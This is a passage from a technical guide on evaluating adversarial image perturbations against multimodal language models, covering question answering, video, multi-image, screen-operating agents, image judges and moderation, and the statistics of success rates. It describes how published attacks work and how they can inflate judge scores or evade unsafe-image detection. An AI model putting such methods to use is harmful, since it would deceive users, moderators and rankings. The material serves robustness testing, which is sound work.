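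Counting may in fact be more fragile, because guessing also raises accuracy on counting questions. If "2" were the right answer to 20% of them, counting would have kept only 39% of its margin over guessing under MABA. Pairing each question with an unrelated photograph, as suggested for comparing training recipes, would measure how accurate guessing is for each question type.

A tester can also make guessing less useful by asking yes/no questions in pairs, one about something in the photograph and one about something absent from it, and giving credit only if both answers are right. A model that always answers "yes" then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

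Useful questions for a targeted attack have different answers for the original and target images. If the original shows a bird and the target a crocodile, "How many legs does this animal have?" distinguishes them, but "Is the animal outdoors?" probably does not. An answer of two means the original content survived, and an answer of four means the attacker controlled the answer. Any other answer means the attack disrupted the model without controlling its answer.

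Questions can reveal damage that a targeted caption test misses. Nie and colleagues tested six commercial models on VQAv2 questions. O-Attack lowered their average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%, and the older M-Attack lowered it to 29.3%. M-Attack thus removed more than half of the models' accuracy, although in the captioning test it made a nearly identical set of models describe the target image only about 40% of the time. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is rough.

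Accuracy on VQAv2 also depends on how the tester asks and scores the questions. Claude 4.6 got 45.2% on clean images in Nie and colleagues' test, while the older Claude 4.5 got 72.41% in Li and colleagues'. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so only changes within one study are worth comparing. In Li and colleagues' study, MABA lowered the question scores of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by between 11 and 22 points, less than half as much as it lowered each model's caption score.

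### Reading text

Text may survive an attack better than objects do, because letters have sharp, high-contrast edges and turning one word into another takes precise changes in one small area. Most surrogate attacks match whole scenes, so they are unlikely to make such changes. However, a single wrong digit can ruin an answer, and the model often can't use the surrounding words to correct a number.

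In *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Hu, Yu and colleagues criticised existing tests for covering only simple tasks such as classification and short captions, and added open-ended questions and text recognition. On captions, their attack reached up to 84.8% success against GPT-4o and 47.1% against Claude 3.5, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On text recognition, it reached 31% against GPT-4o and 24% against Claude 3.5, even though they doubled the budget to 16/255.

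The gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to 7, so GPT-4o's much greater vulnerability on captions did not carry over to text. It is less certain that text is harder to attack in general, because many different sentences can count as a successful caption, while a test of reading may require an exact word. The later *Omni-Attack* (CVPR 2026), by several of the same researchers, focuses on open-ended questions.

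One of Nie and colleagues' examples also suggests that models can still read text in an image when they misidentify the main object. They altered a picture of a motorboat so that models would mistake it for sheep in a field, then tested it on 19 models. All 19 mentioned sheep, but five also reported the name "Yamaha" from the boat. This is only one picture, but a caption test would have counted most of these answers simply as successful attacks.

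To test reading, a tester needs images whose exact text is known, such as receipts, street signs and charts. The model can copy out the text in each image and then answer a question that depends on it, such as whether a receipt's total is above 50. Any noise may make small print illegible, so the tester also needs a version of each image in which every pixel value moves up or down at random by the full perturbation budget. If the model misreads these versions as often as the attacked ones, the attack is no more effective than random noise.

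### Several images at once

Newer models can take several images in one prompt, for instance to compare two products. The visual tokens of all the images enter the language model as one sequence, often with labels such as "image 1" between them. An attacker may control only one of the images, such as an advert on a web page. The unaltered images could help the model answer correctly, but the altered image could disturb how the model processes the others, because information passes between tokens in the sequence.

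In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this situation using universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns of pixel changes that can be added to any image. They trained the patterns on Mantis-CLIP, an open model for multi-image tasks, with 17,000 samples and a perturbation budget of 12/255.

Part of the training objective lowers the probability of the correct answer. Another part makes tokens from unaltered images and text attend more to the altered images, so the damage spreads. A third part weakens the link between each altered image and its number label, so the attack depends less on where the image appears.

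LAMP succeeded 75.8% of the time with two altered images per prompt, averaged over seven open models and five sets of questions. The strongest earlier attacks averaged 56.3%. Altering a second image raised LAMP's success rate a lot, but altering more than two barely helped. The attack worked best when the altered images came first.

However, Ishmam and colleagues count any wrong answer as a successful attack and do not mention excluding questions that a model already got wrong on clean images. Such errors probably make up a good part of the counted successes. An attack should work best on its own surrogate, here Mantis-CLIP, but the success rate on that model was 71.9%, the joint lowest of the seven, while the highest was 79.9%, on Qwen-VL-Chat. Ishmam and colleagues describe the Mantis family as the best open models for multi-image tasks, so the other models may have made more mistakes even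 without the attack.

Guessing can also inflate attack success rates. LAMP's lowest rate on any question set was 59.7%, on NLVR2, where the model has to decide whether a statement about two photographs is true. A model that guessed at random would be wrong, and so count as successfully attacked, 50% of the time. LAMP's 19.5-point lead over earlier attacks is more trustworthy than its 75.8% success rate, because errors on clean images raise the rate of every attack.

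The results also do not show how far the damage spreads to unaltered images. On one question set, versions of LAMP that left out two of the objective's five parts reached 67% to 69%, compared with 73% for the full version, so spreading may contribute only a few points.

A more direct test is to give the model four images, one of them altered, and ask three questions: one about the altered image, one about an unaltered image, and one that requires comparing the two. If accuracy falls on the question about the unaltered image, the effect has spread beyond the altered one. The altered image should appear in each of the four positions equally often, since position affects the result.

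### Video with unknown frame sampling

Video models usually process only some of the frames, for example eight spread evenly over a clip. If an attacker alters only a few frames, the model may never receive them.

*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) introduces I2V-MLLM, an attack that computes its perturbations on an image model such as BLIP-2. It cuts the video into short segments and takes the first frame of each as a key frame, which makes 30% of all frames key frames. It then alters the key frames, within a limit of 16/255, to push their features away from the originals, both in the encoder and after the Q-Former. It copies each key frame's perturbation to every frame in the same segment.

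For a ten-second clip with 300 frames, this gives 90 key frames. If the attacker altered only those, a model that samples eight frames would receive two or three altered ones on average. With copying, all eight are altered.

Huang and colleagues tested four open video models and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly on the clean video. The success rates with BLIP-2 as the surrogate, in per cent, were:

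| Target model | Only key frames altered | Perturbation copied to all frames |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 37.69 | 48.39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 23.34 | 45.54 |
| VideoChat | 23.67 | 63.09 |
| Video-LLaMA | 45.89 | 74.91 |
| Average | 32.65 | 57.98 |

VideoChat seemed as robust as LLaVA-NeXT-Video when only the key frames were altered, but it was much more vulnerable when all frames were. A tester who altered only some of the frames could therefore think a model was robust when it had just happened to sample unaltered ones. Copying the perturbation unchanged from the key frames to the others also worked better than adjusting it to follow motion (42.69%) or blending it between key frames (52.55%).

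The choice of surrogate may partly explain the two highest rates, because VideoChat and Video-LLaMA both reuse parts of BLIP-2. All four models are also fairly old designs and use the same 7-billion-parameter language model, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

The questions were also easy in that a model needs only one good frame to answer them, for example to say what a man is catching. A test of video understanding should include questions about order, such as whether a woman picked up her bag before or after she opened the door. Answers to these questions could be more fragile, because the model has to recognise both events, or more robust, if it can work out the order from a few frames in which the perturbation failed.

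For a closed video service, it makes sense to alter every frame first, to measure the attack's effect when it is certain to reach the model. Altering only 30% of the frames then shows how much the service's frame sampling protects the model.

### Sound alongside the picture

Some models, such as MiniCPM-o, also take audio. An attack on the picture leaves the soundtrack intact, so the model may still identify a dog by its barking when it no longer recognises the dog on screen. Or the model may rely on the picture and ignore the sound.

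A tester can check whether sound makes up for an altered picture by running each clip in four versions, with the picture clean or altered and the sound on or muted. Suppose altering the picture lowers accuracy by 40 points when the clip is muted but by only 15 when the sound is on. The soundtrack has made up for 25 of the 40 points. Some questions should depend only on the sound, such as what a speaker said. If altering the picture lowers accuracy on those, it has also impaired the model's handling of sound.

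Altering the sound is a separate attack. It needs its own surrogate, because an image encoder such as CLIP has no gradient for a sound wave. It also needs its own limit on how much the sound may change, because a limit of 16/255 per pixel value has no direct equivalent for audio. Results for altered sound and altered pictures are therefore best reported separately, even when they come from the same clips.

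### Extended reasoning

Many current models can write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and users can often choose how much they reason. More reasoning could weaken an attack if it brings up details that contradict the first impression, such as feathers on an apparent crocodile. It could also strengthen the attack, because a quick answer may be a vague mixture of the original and the target, while a longer chain may settle on the target and add convincing details.

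The answers about the motorboat show both tendencies, but they don't show that reasoning effort causes either one. GPT-5.4 combined the conflicting evidence into a plausible scene of three sheep peeking out of a trailer, while Qwen 3.5 called the picture surreal and digitally manipulated. Extra reasoning could lead to either kind of answer.

Nie and colleagues tested whether reasoning protects GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from attack, using five levels of effort from no reasoning to extra-high. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% at high effort, and the average similarity to the target rose from 0.601 to 0.649. They also show an image on which the attack failed without reasoning but succeeded at high effort. They conclude that more reasoning is not a reliable defence and can amplify the errors.

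Whether a difference of 6 points means anything depends on the number of images, which Nie and colleagues do not report. Their main experiments used 1,000, but the whole-number percentages here would fit a sample of about 100. If reasoning made no difference, the usual test statistic would be

z = (0.70 − 0.64) / √( 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 / n )

where n is the number of images at each effort level and 0.67 is the average of the two rates. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance:

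| Images at each level | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.85 | 0.004 |

The difference would be convincing with 1,000 images, but with 100 it could easily be chance, because the data would be compatible with anything from a 7-point fall to a 19-point rise.

This calculation treats the two groups of images as separate. If both effort levels used the same images, as seems likely, counting only the images whose outcome changed is a more sensitive test, as suggested for comparing surrogate sets. With 100 images, a 6-point rise could mean that reasoning turned six failures into successes and no successes into failures, which gives a p-value of 0.03. It could also mean eight changes one way and two the other (p = 0.11), or 15 and nine (p = 0.31). Nie and colleagues don't report outcomes for individual images, so nobody else can run this test. Five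 effort levels, two models and two attacks also allow many comparisons, so a single gap of this size would not be surprising.

It is therefore unproven that reasoning amplifies the attack. There is better support for the claim that reasoning is not a reliable defence, at least for describing images, since the attack still succeeded in 70% of cases at high reasoning effort.

Describing an image also gives a model little to reason about. Reasoning is more likely to help with a question such as "Which animal is this, and which three visible features support that?", because the model has to check its answer against the picture.

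A better experiment would use the same images at every effort level and collect several answers for each image. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some outcomes will change even if the effort level does not. Running the lowest effort level twice shows how many outcomes change this way. The experiment would also include clean images at every level, since more reasoning might change accuracy even without an attack.

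Changing the effort could also distort the scores. It could change the model's descriptions of both the altered image and the target image, and two long, detailed descriptions might match better or worse than two short ones for reasons unrelated to the attack. Using one fixed description of each target image avoids this.

The experiment also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 percentage points, a tester needs about 960 images per level if each level uses different images. If both levels use the same images, about 430 are enough, assuming the outcome changes between levels for a fifth of them.

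### Zooming, cropping and operating a screen

Some models can crop or enlarge part of an image while they reason and then process the result as a new image. This may weaken the attack, because enlarging a region also stretches the perturbation and moves its pixels into different patches. M-Attack and its successors partly account for this by optimising on random crops, but M-Attack's crops cover at least half of the image, and a close-up of a small detail covers much less.

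However, a second look does not give independent evidence, because the crop still contains altered pixels. Suppose the attack fools the model 60% of the time on each look. It would fool the model on both looks 36% of the time if the looks were independent, but 60% of the time if it succeeded on the crop whenever it succeeded on the whole image. Zooming also adds a new way to fail, since a model that has misjudged the picture may enlarge the wrong part.

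The tester can separate these effects by controlling what the zoom tool returns. The model is run with no tool, with a tool that returns the altered pixels, and with a tool that returns the same region from the clean image. If the answers improve only with the clean region, the model can correct a mistake when it sees clean pixels, but the perturbation still works after cropping. If they don't improve even with the clean region, the model is keeping its first answer or zooming in on the wrong place. This test requires a model that lets the tester supply the tool. For a service with a built-in zoom, the tester can only compare runs with the tool switched on and off.

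When a model operates a computer, it repeatedly receives a screenshot, then clicks or types something. An attacker will usually control only a small part of the page, such as an advert or a product photo, and the browser may resize it or scroll it to a new position. The small area and these changes make an attack harder, but a long task gives the attack more opportunities to succeed. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of an error that the model never corrects, about 64% of the tasks will fail.

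The task completion rate alone does not show which stage of a task failed. Li and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial images reduced the route completion rate of driving systems built on multimodal models by 61.11%. That number combines mistaken perception, poor decisions and failed recovery. For a screen task, the tester can check perception separately by asking the model what is on the screen, as well as checking whether it completed the task. This question is best asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because it might prompt the model to look again.

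Suppose the model completes 80 tasks on unaltered screens, and the tester repeats them with one altered image on the page:

| | Task completed | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image described correctly | 28 | 2 |
| Altered image described wrongly | 20 | 30 |

In this invented example, the attack caused a wrong description in 50 of the 80 tasks (63%), but 32 tasks failed (40%). In 20 tasks the model succeeded despite a wrong description, because it recovered or because the mistake did not matter. The tester can tell which by asking the model for another description after the next screenshot. The two failures with a correct description may not be due to the attack, so the tester should also repeat the tasks on unaltered screens to see how often the model fails without it.

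The tasks should include some where a mistake is easy to undo, such as opening the wrong product page, and some where it isn't, such as submitting a form. A model that usually recovers on its second look will do well on the first kind but may do badly on the second. Testers should run these tasks on a website copy they control, with no real accounts or payments.

### Models that judge other images

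Developers also use multimodal models to judge images, for example to rate how well a generated picture matches its prompt. An attacker then wants a higher score and has no need to make the model describe a different object. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, divide these judges into three types:

| Type of judge | How it scores a picture | Example for the prompt "a red cube on a blue ball" |
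|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Asks one yes/no question and uses the probability of "yes" | Does this figure show a red cube on a blue ball? |
| Decomposition | Asks several small questions and combines the answers | Is there a cube? Is it red? Is it on a ball? |
| Direct rating | Asks for a number, sometimes with reasons | Rate the match from 0 to 100 |

The same perturbation can affect a token-probability judge and a decomposition judge differently. If it raises the probability of "yes" from 0.40 to 0.48, the token-probability judge's score rises by 8 points out of 100, although its most likely answer is still "no". If a decomposition judge counts the "yes" answers to five questions, its score changes only in steps of 20 points, so a small perturbation may not change it.

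Wang and colleagues report that attacks adapted from existing methods inflated the scores given by all three types of judge. The gains were often limited, which they attribute to the attacker's inability to choose the judge's instructions and to how differently the three types work. They point out that inflated scores could distort public rankings of image generators or introduce errors into models trained on those scores.

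An average gain in score is hard to interpret, since 5 extra points may change many rankings or none. A tester could instead collect pairs of pictures where people clearly prefer one, alter the other, and count how often it then scores higher than the preferred one. Random noise of the same size as the alteration is a useful baseline here too.

The judge models that score most of the transfer attacks discussed so far are less exposed because they compare two texts and never receive the altered image. Nie and colleagues found that altered images can also undermine image-moderation models, which do receive them.

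### A task matrix

Few evaluators will need every test in the matrix below. The first four rows suit almost any multimodal model, and the first three can share one set of photographs. Each of the other rows is worth adding when the target model has the ability it tests and people rely on that ability. Each row pairs an attack with a comparison that helps rule out another explanation for a bad result.

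| Task | Material | What to record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Everyday photographs | Whether the original or target content appears | Clean photographs |
| Paired yes/no questions | The same photographs | Both answers right | Unrelated photographs |
| Counting | The same photographs | Right number | Unrelated photographs |
| Reading | Receipts, signs and charts | Exact words or figures | Random noise of the same size |
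| Several images | Four images, one altered | Accuracy on questions about the unaltered images | The same prompt with no image altered |
| Video | Clips with questions about objects and order | Accuracy with every frame altered | Only 30% of frames altered |
| Sound and picture | Clips with informative sound | Accuracy with an altered picture | The same clips muted |
| Reasoning effort | Questions that require checking details | Images where the outcome changes between lowest and highest effort | Lowest effort run twice |
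| Zooming | Photographs with one small, important detail | Answer after zooming | A zoom tool that returns clean pixels |
| Operating a screen | Tasks the model completes on unaltered pages | Wrong descriptions and failed tasks, separately | Unaltered pages run again |
| Judging images | Pairs with a clear human preference | How often the worse picture wins | Random noise of the same size |

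## Scoring answers and counting successes

A caption test might produce a thousand captions, one for each altered image. A program then marks each caption right or wrong, and the scoring rule it uses can change the success rate as much as the choice of attack does.

### Counting shared words

The older method counts the words that an answer shares with captions written by people. BLEU-1 counts single words, and BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four. CIDEr also compares runs of words, but gives more weight to those that are rare across all the captions. Its standard version lowers the score when the answer and the reference differ in length, and scores can exceed 100.

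An example from Li and colleagues, who developed MABA, shows the weakness of this approach. The human caption is "a black bird is eating an apple in a pot of dirt". For the altered image, a model wrote "a person is riding a boat with a large crocodile on top of it". Four of its 14 words match ("a" twice, "is" and "of"), so its BLEU-1 against that caption is 29%. A correct answer such as "crow pecking fruit outdoors" would get zero. COCO provides several captions per image, which makes matches more likely for both correct and wrong answers.

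The problem is worse when models write in different styles. These are CIDEr scores and judge-model scores for five of the models that Li and colleagues tested:

| Target model | CIDEr, clean | Judge, clean | CIDEr, AttackVLM | Judge, AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, trained further on COCO captions | 150.81 | 77.26 | 135.22 | 73.55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 132.19 | 81.97 | 82.44 | 68.45 |
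| InternVL3-8B | 61.89 | 79.82 | 52.90 | 68.85 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 47.61 | 79.56 | 57.81 | 61.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.48 | 80.47 | 35.57 | 62.26 |

Qwen2.5-VL's CIDEr score on clean images is about a third of LLaVA-OneVision's, although their judge scores are almost equal. LLaVA-OneVision has a much higher CIDEr score under attack than Qwen2.5-VL has on clean images. MiniCPM-o's CIDEr score rises by 10 points under attack, while its judge score falls by 18.

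Style is the likely reason, because newer models often write longer and more ornate sentences than COCO's captions. For example, one accurate answer about purple flowers in a vase has 20 words, while the human caption has 12. If an attack made MiniCPM-o's answers shorter and plainer, CIDEr could rise even as the content got worse. This explanation is a guess, since Li and colleagues don't discuss the rise. Still, a measure that can improve when answers get worse is a poor basis for a robustness claim.

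### Judge scores and thresholds

Let s(a, b) be the similarity, from 0 to 1, that a judge model gives two texts, and suppose the target model has described the altered image, the original and the target image. With a threshold τ, usually 0.5, the two kinds of success are

targeted: s(altered, target) > τ

untargeted: s(altered, original) < τ

An answer about neither picture therefore counts as a success under the untargeted criterion but as a failure under the targeted one. Li, Xu and colleagues measured MPCAttack by both criteria. On Claude 3.5, its success rate was 8.2% targeted and 66.7% untargeted.

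Some of that 66.7% may have little to do with the attack. Chain of Attack, an older method, almost never made Claude 3.5 describe the target image (0.1%), yet its untargeted rate was 36.1%, compared with 5% to 7% on the other three closed models. Perhaps Claude 3.5 describes the same picture differently each time, or any noise changes its descriptions. Testers can check the first explanation by having the model describe each clean image twice and scoring one description against the other, and the second by running a random-noise control.

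The threshold matters just as much. Li and colleagues sorted their judge's scores into four bands, which is enough to calculate the untargeted success rate at three thresholds. The averages over their seven models, in per cent, are:

| Images | Score below 0.25 | Score below 0.5 | Score below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 5.9 | 28.0 |
| AnyAttack | 11.2 | 30.1 | 59.5 |
| FOA-Attack | 23.0 | 43.8 | 69.5 |
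| MABA | 45.4 | 67.6 | 85.0 |

(The text of the MABA study gives an average of 55.30% below 0.5 for MABA, but its own table averages 67.6%.)

MABA succeeds twice as often as FOA-Attack at the strictest threshold, but only about a fifth more often at the loosest, where 28% of clean images also count as successful attacks. A threshold of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise on average, but not for every model, since MiniGPT-4's answers to clean images score below it 19% of the time.

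Nie and colleagues varied the success threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on 19 models. O-Attack stayed ahead of FOA-Attack over most of that range, so its lead does not depend on the usual choice of 0.5. The ranking of the target models is less stable. M-Attack succeeded more often on Claude 4.6 than on Grok 4.3 (42.8% vs. 37.6%), but the average similarity to the target was higher on Grok 4.3 (0.469 vs. 0.452). Reporting both the success rate and the average similarity shows where they rank models differently.

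The judge's instructions also affect the scores. In Li and colleagues' prompt, the main objects are worth 40% of the score, actions and relationships 30%, attributes such as colour 20%, and fluency 10%, with an adjustment of up to 0.1 either way. Nie and colleagues used the same prompt as Li, Xu and colleagues, telling the judge to ignore fine details and reward a matching main subject.

Suppose the reference is "a man riding a red motorcycle" and the answer is "a man standing beside a blue motorcycle". Under the first prompt, the answer earns 0.4 for the objects and 0.1 for fluency, but a deduction for serious errors could bring it below 0.5. Under the second, it could earn 0.7 for having the same subject. So the same answer may count as an untargeted success in one study and a failure in the other.

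Evaluators also choose the reference text, and this choice may partly explain why MPCAttack succeeded much less often on Flickr photographs than on ImageNet ones (23.2% against 78.4% for targeted attacks on GPT-4o). Li, Xu and colleagues used human captions as the reference for Flickr, but the target model's own descriptions for ImageNet. They suggest that the five captions for each Flickr picture describe it from different perspectives, so one answer cannot cover them all.

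References that are harder to match could explain the lower targeted rate, but they should have raised the untargeted rate, which instead fell from 98.7% to 61.8%, so the pictures probably matter too. Scoring the same Flickr answers against both kinds of reference would separate the two effects.

### Right answers in the wrong format

Question answering seems easier to score, because the answers are short. For VQAv2, ten people answered each question, and a model's answer earns

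accuracy = min( n / 3, 1 )

where n is the number of people who gave the same answer. The match is between words, not meanings. Asked how many flowers were in the vase, a model in Li and colleagues' study answered "many", while the reference answer was "lot". Unless some of the ten people also wrote "many", this answer earns nothing.

Answer format may explain some strangely low clean scores. For example, Nie and colleagues report clean scores of 45.2% for both Claude 4.6 and Grok 4.1, and 78.8% for Qwen 3.5. They don't explain the gap, but a model that answers in full sentences would lose many points for its format.

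Such losses also distort the measured effect of an attack. Suppose a model answers correctly on 80% of clean images and 40% of altered ones, but the scoring rejects two fifths of its right answers because of their wording. The measured scores are then 48% and 24%, a drop of 24 points instead of 40, although the score still halves. If the attack also makes the answers longer or more hesitant, the measured proportional drop will be wrong too.

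To fix this, the tester can ask for a word or a short phrase, as Li and colleagues did, and then read a sample of the clean answers that scored zero. If many of them are correct, the tester needs to fix the prompt or the scoring before running any attacks.

Yes/no questions avoid most wording problems, but a model's tendency to answer "no" can distort the results. The MME benchmark has two questions per picture, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". Li, Xu and colleagues used only the "yes" questions because the others often didn't fit the image. A model that says "no" whenever it is unsure will then look resistant to targeted attacks and vulnerable to untargeted ones. MPCAttack's success rates against Claude 3.5, 10.0% targeted and 64.1% untargeted, fit this pattern. Replacing the faulty "no" questions would show whether the model says "no" to everything.

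### Checking the judge against people

None of the three groups reports comparing its judge's verdicts with human judgments. A modest check would require people to read only a few hundred answers.

For a targeted attack, two people decide whether the answer describes the target image. They should look at the image itself, since the target model's description of it may be wrong. They should not know which attack produced the answer or what score the judge gave it. It makes sense to include extra answers with scores near the threshold, where mistakes are most likely, and then weight them so that the sample matches the full set. A third person can settle disagreements.

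The check yields two numbers. Let h be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and f the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

Suppose h is 90% and f is 15%. An observed rate of 30% then corresponds to a true rate of 20%, and an observed rate of 80% to a true rate of 87%. The judge's mistakes make a resistant model look weaker than it is and a vulnerable one look stronger.

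Both h and f may differ between target models. A judge could score short, plain answers accurately but make more errors on Seed 2.0's answers, which mix details from the original and target images. The human sample should therefore include answers from every model in the comparison.

### Points lost and share lost

Li and colleagues report that MABA causes a 31.63% relative drop in question-answering accuracy. The average over the seven models falls from 72.0% to 49.4%, or by about 22.7 percentage points.

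The larger number is a relative fall. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, lost 28.7 points, or 35.4% of its clean accuracy. Averaging the relative falls across models gives 31.6%, which matches the reported number apart from rounding. The 58.37% drop in caption scores is also relative, and the average judge score fell by about 44 points out of 100.

The two ways of reporting can rank models differently, as MiniGPT-4's question-answering results showed. The same happened when Nie and colleagues asked two models to detect unsafe images, with and without O-Attack:

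| Model | Detected, clean | Detected, O-Attack | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% | 67.2 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% | 64.7 | 98% |

GPT-5.5 lost more points, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost a larger share of its detections. Someone running a moderation service will care most about the detection rate under attack, which is lower for Claude Opus 4.8.

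Errors on clean images inflate success rates here, as they did for LAMP. Nie and colleagues count every unsafe image that the model classifies as safe, including those it misses without an attack. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 is 90.9%, but GPT-5.5 already missed 23.7% of the clean images. A tester who excludes the images a model already misses has to report how many remain, because the set will differ between models.

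### Rankings that change with the attack

A table of scores under one attack invites the reader to rank the models. These are the places that Li and colleagues' seven models take by judge score on altered images, with 1 for the highest score:

| Target model | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | FOA-Attack | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, trained further on COCO captions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
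| InternVL3-8B | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

InternVL3-8B ranks second under AttackVLM and last under FOA-Attack. Its clean score does not explain the change, because its ranks are the same when models are ordered by the share of their clean score they keep.

The exact rankings are less reliable than they look. Under FOA-Attack, the bottom five models were within about four points of each other, so InternVL3-8B could easily have ranked fifth instead of last. The comparison with LLaVA-OneVision is more convincing. The two models were nearly level under AttackVLM (68.85 and 68.45), but InternVL3-8B was more than 14 points behind under FOA-Attack.

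A tester who wants to rank models should therefore run several attacks and report each model's lowest score, because an attacker needs only one method that works. In this study the lowest score always comes from MABA, but a new attack could change the ranking again.

### Success at smaller budgets

The perturbation budget can change the picture too. Nie and colleagues ran five attacks on six commercial models at three budgets. The average targeted success rates, in per cent, were:

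| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2 | 29.7 | 39.7 |
| FOA-Attack | 14.7 | 34.3 | 46.2 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 33.2 | 55.7 | 69.2 |
| MPCAttack | 34.3 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| O-Attack | 47.7 | 67.3 | 81.4 |

O-Attack has the highest average success rate at every budget, and at 12/255 it does about as well as MPCAttack does at 16/255. The rates behind these averages differ widely between models. At 8/255, Kimi K2.5 seemed by far the most robust of the six, with O-Attack succeeding 25% of the time, compared with at least 40% on the others. At 12/255 the rate on Kimi K2.5 was 67%, almost exactly the average, so a test at only one budget would have missed how quickly its resistance disappeared.

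A budget also sets only the maximum change, so attacks with the same budget can alter an image by different amounts. With a limit of 16/255, M-Attack changed pixel values by about 8.7 steps on average, O-Attack by 9.4 and MPCAttack by 10.6. These differences are small enough to keep the comparison fair, but an attack that uses more of its budget may be easier to notice.

A point at zero, where the tester sends the clean image, is worth adding. For a targeted attack, it gives the share of pairs whose descriptions match by chance. That share is likely to be higher if both sets of pictures mostly show people in streets than if one shows animals and the other kitchens.

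### How precise a success rate is

The rates on individual models at 8/255 and 12/255 are all whole percentages, so they too probably come from about 100 images per model. The rates at 16/255 come from Nie and colleagues' main experiment, which used 1,000 images. The change from 12/255 to 16/255 on each curve may therefore reflect a different set of images as well as a larger budget.

The number of images determines how precise a rate can be. For a success rate p measured on n images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

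p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a tester repeated the experiment many times with fresh images, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. O-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 was 52% at 8/255, which gives an interval of 42% to 62% with 100 images. At 16/255 the rate was 77.2%, which gives an interval of 74.6% to 79.8% with 1,000 images.

This formula fails near 0% and 100%. M-Attack's success rate on Kimi K2.5 at 8/255 was 2%, and with 100 images the formula puts the lower end of the interval below zero. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages can calculate, runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

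Choosing n takes care because there can be more scored answers than images. Almost all of Li, Xu and colleagues' rates on Flickr are multiples of 0.02%, which fits 5,000 comparisons from 1,000 images with five captions each. If the attack fails on an image, it will probably fail against all five captions, so the comparisons are not independent.

The 5,162 questions in Li and colleagues' study also cover only 1,000 images. The margin of error on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy of 52.37% under MABA is somewhere between about 1.4 points, if every question is independent, and about 3.1 points, if the model always gets all the questions about an image right or all of them wrong.

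A tester can find a 95% confidence interval for accuracy by resampling the images. The computer draws 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 tested, allowing repeats, and includes all the questions about each. It calculates the accuracy, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method also works for an average over several models that received the same images.

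None of these intervals includes the variation between runs of the attack, which starts from random noise and uses random crops. Li, Xu and colleagues' supplement gives two sets of targeted success rates for MPCAttack with the same main settings:

| Target model | Comparison of attacks | Test of loss settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5% | 31.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.9% | 76.5% |
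| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 58.2% | 62.9% |

They don't say why the rates differ. The rates on GLM-4.1V differ by almost five points, which is more than most of the effects they found when they varied one loss setting over its useful range. Small improvements from tuning an attack are therefore unconvincing unless they persist over several runs.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

When two attacks use the same images, the images where only one attack succeeds are the useful ones for comparing them. Comparing a separate confidence interval for each attack ignores which images those are.

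Let b be the number of images where only the first attack succeeds, and c the number where only the second does. If the attacks are equally good, each of these b + c images is like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With more than about 25 such images, a good approximation is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05.

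Published success rates give b − c but not b + c. Even so, they can sometimes show whether a difference is significant. On Gemini 3.1 at 8/255, O-Attack succeeded on 53 of 100 images and MPCAttack on 48, so b − c is 5. The strongest possible evidence for O-Attack would be b = 5 and c = 0. Five fair coin flips all land the same way 6% of the time, so the p-value cannot be below 0.05.

On Claude 4.6 at 16/255, O-Attack reached 81.6% and MPCAttack 76.7%. The gap is similar, but this test used 1,000 images, so b − c is 49. O-Attack failed on 184 images, so c cannot exceed 184 and b cannot exceed 233. Even at those limits, z is 49/√417, or 2.4, and the p-value is about 0.02. If both attacks used the same images, O-Attack's lead on this model is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of images.

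Most cases fall between these two, and readers can't tell where from the totals. A file with one row per image, containing the answer and the judge's score for each attack, would let anyone run the exact test. Readers could also try another threshold or judge without querying the target model again, which costs money and may no longer be possible.

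## Explaining a low success rate before calling a model robust

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 altered images to a closed model and only 40 succeed. The model may well be robust, but the attack may also have been weak or aimed at too narrow a goal, or the service may have shrunk the images and removed most of the perturbation. Testers can check most of these explanations with a small extra test.

### Why a failed attack proves little

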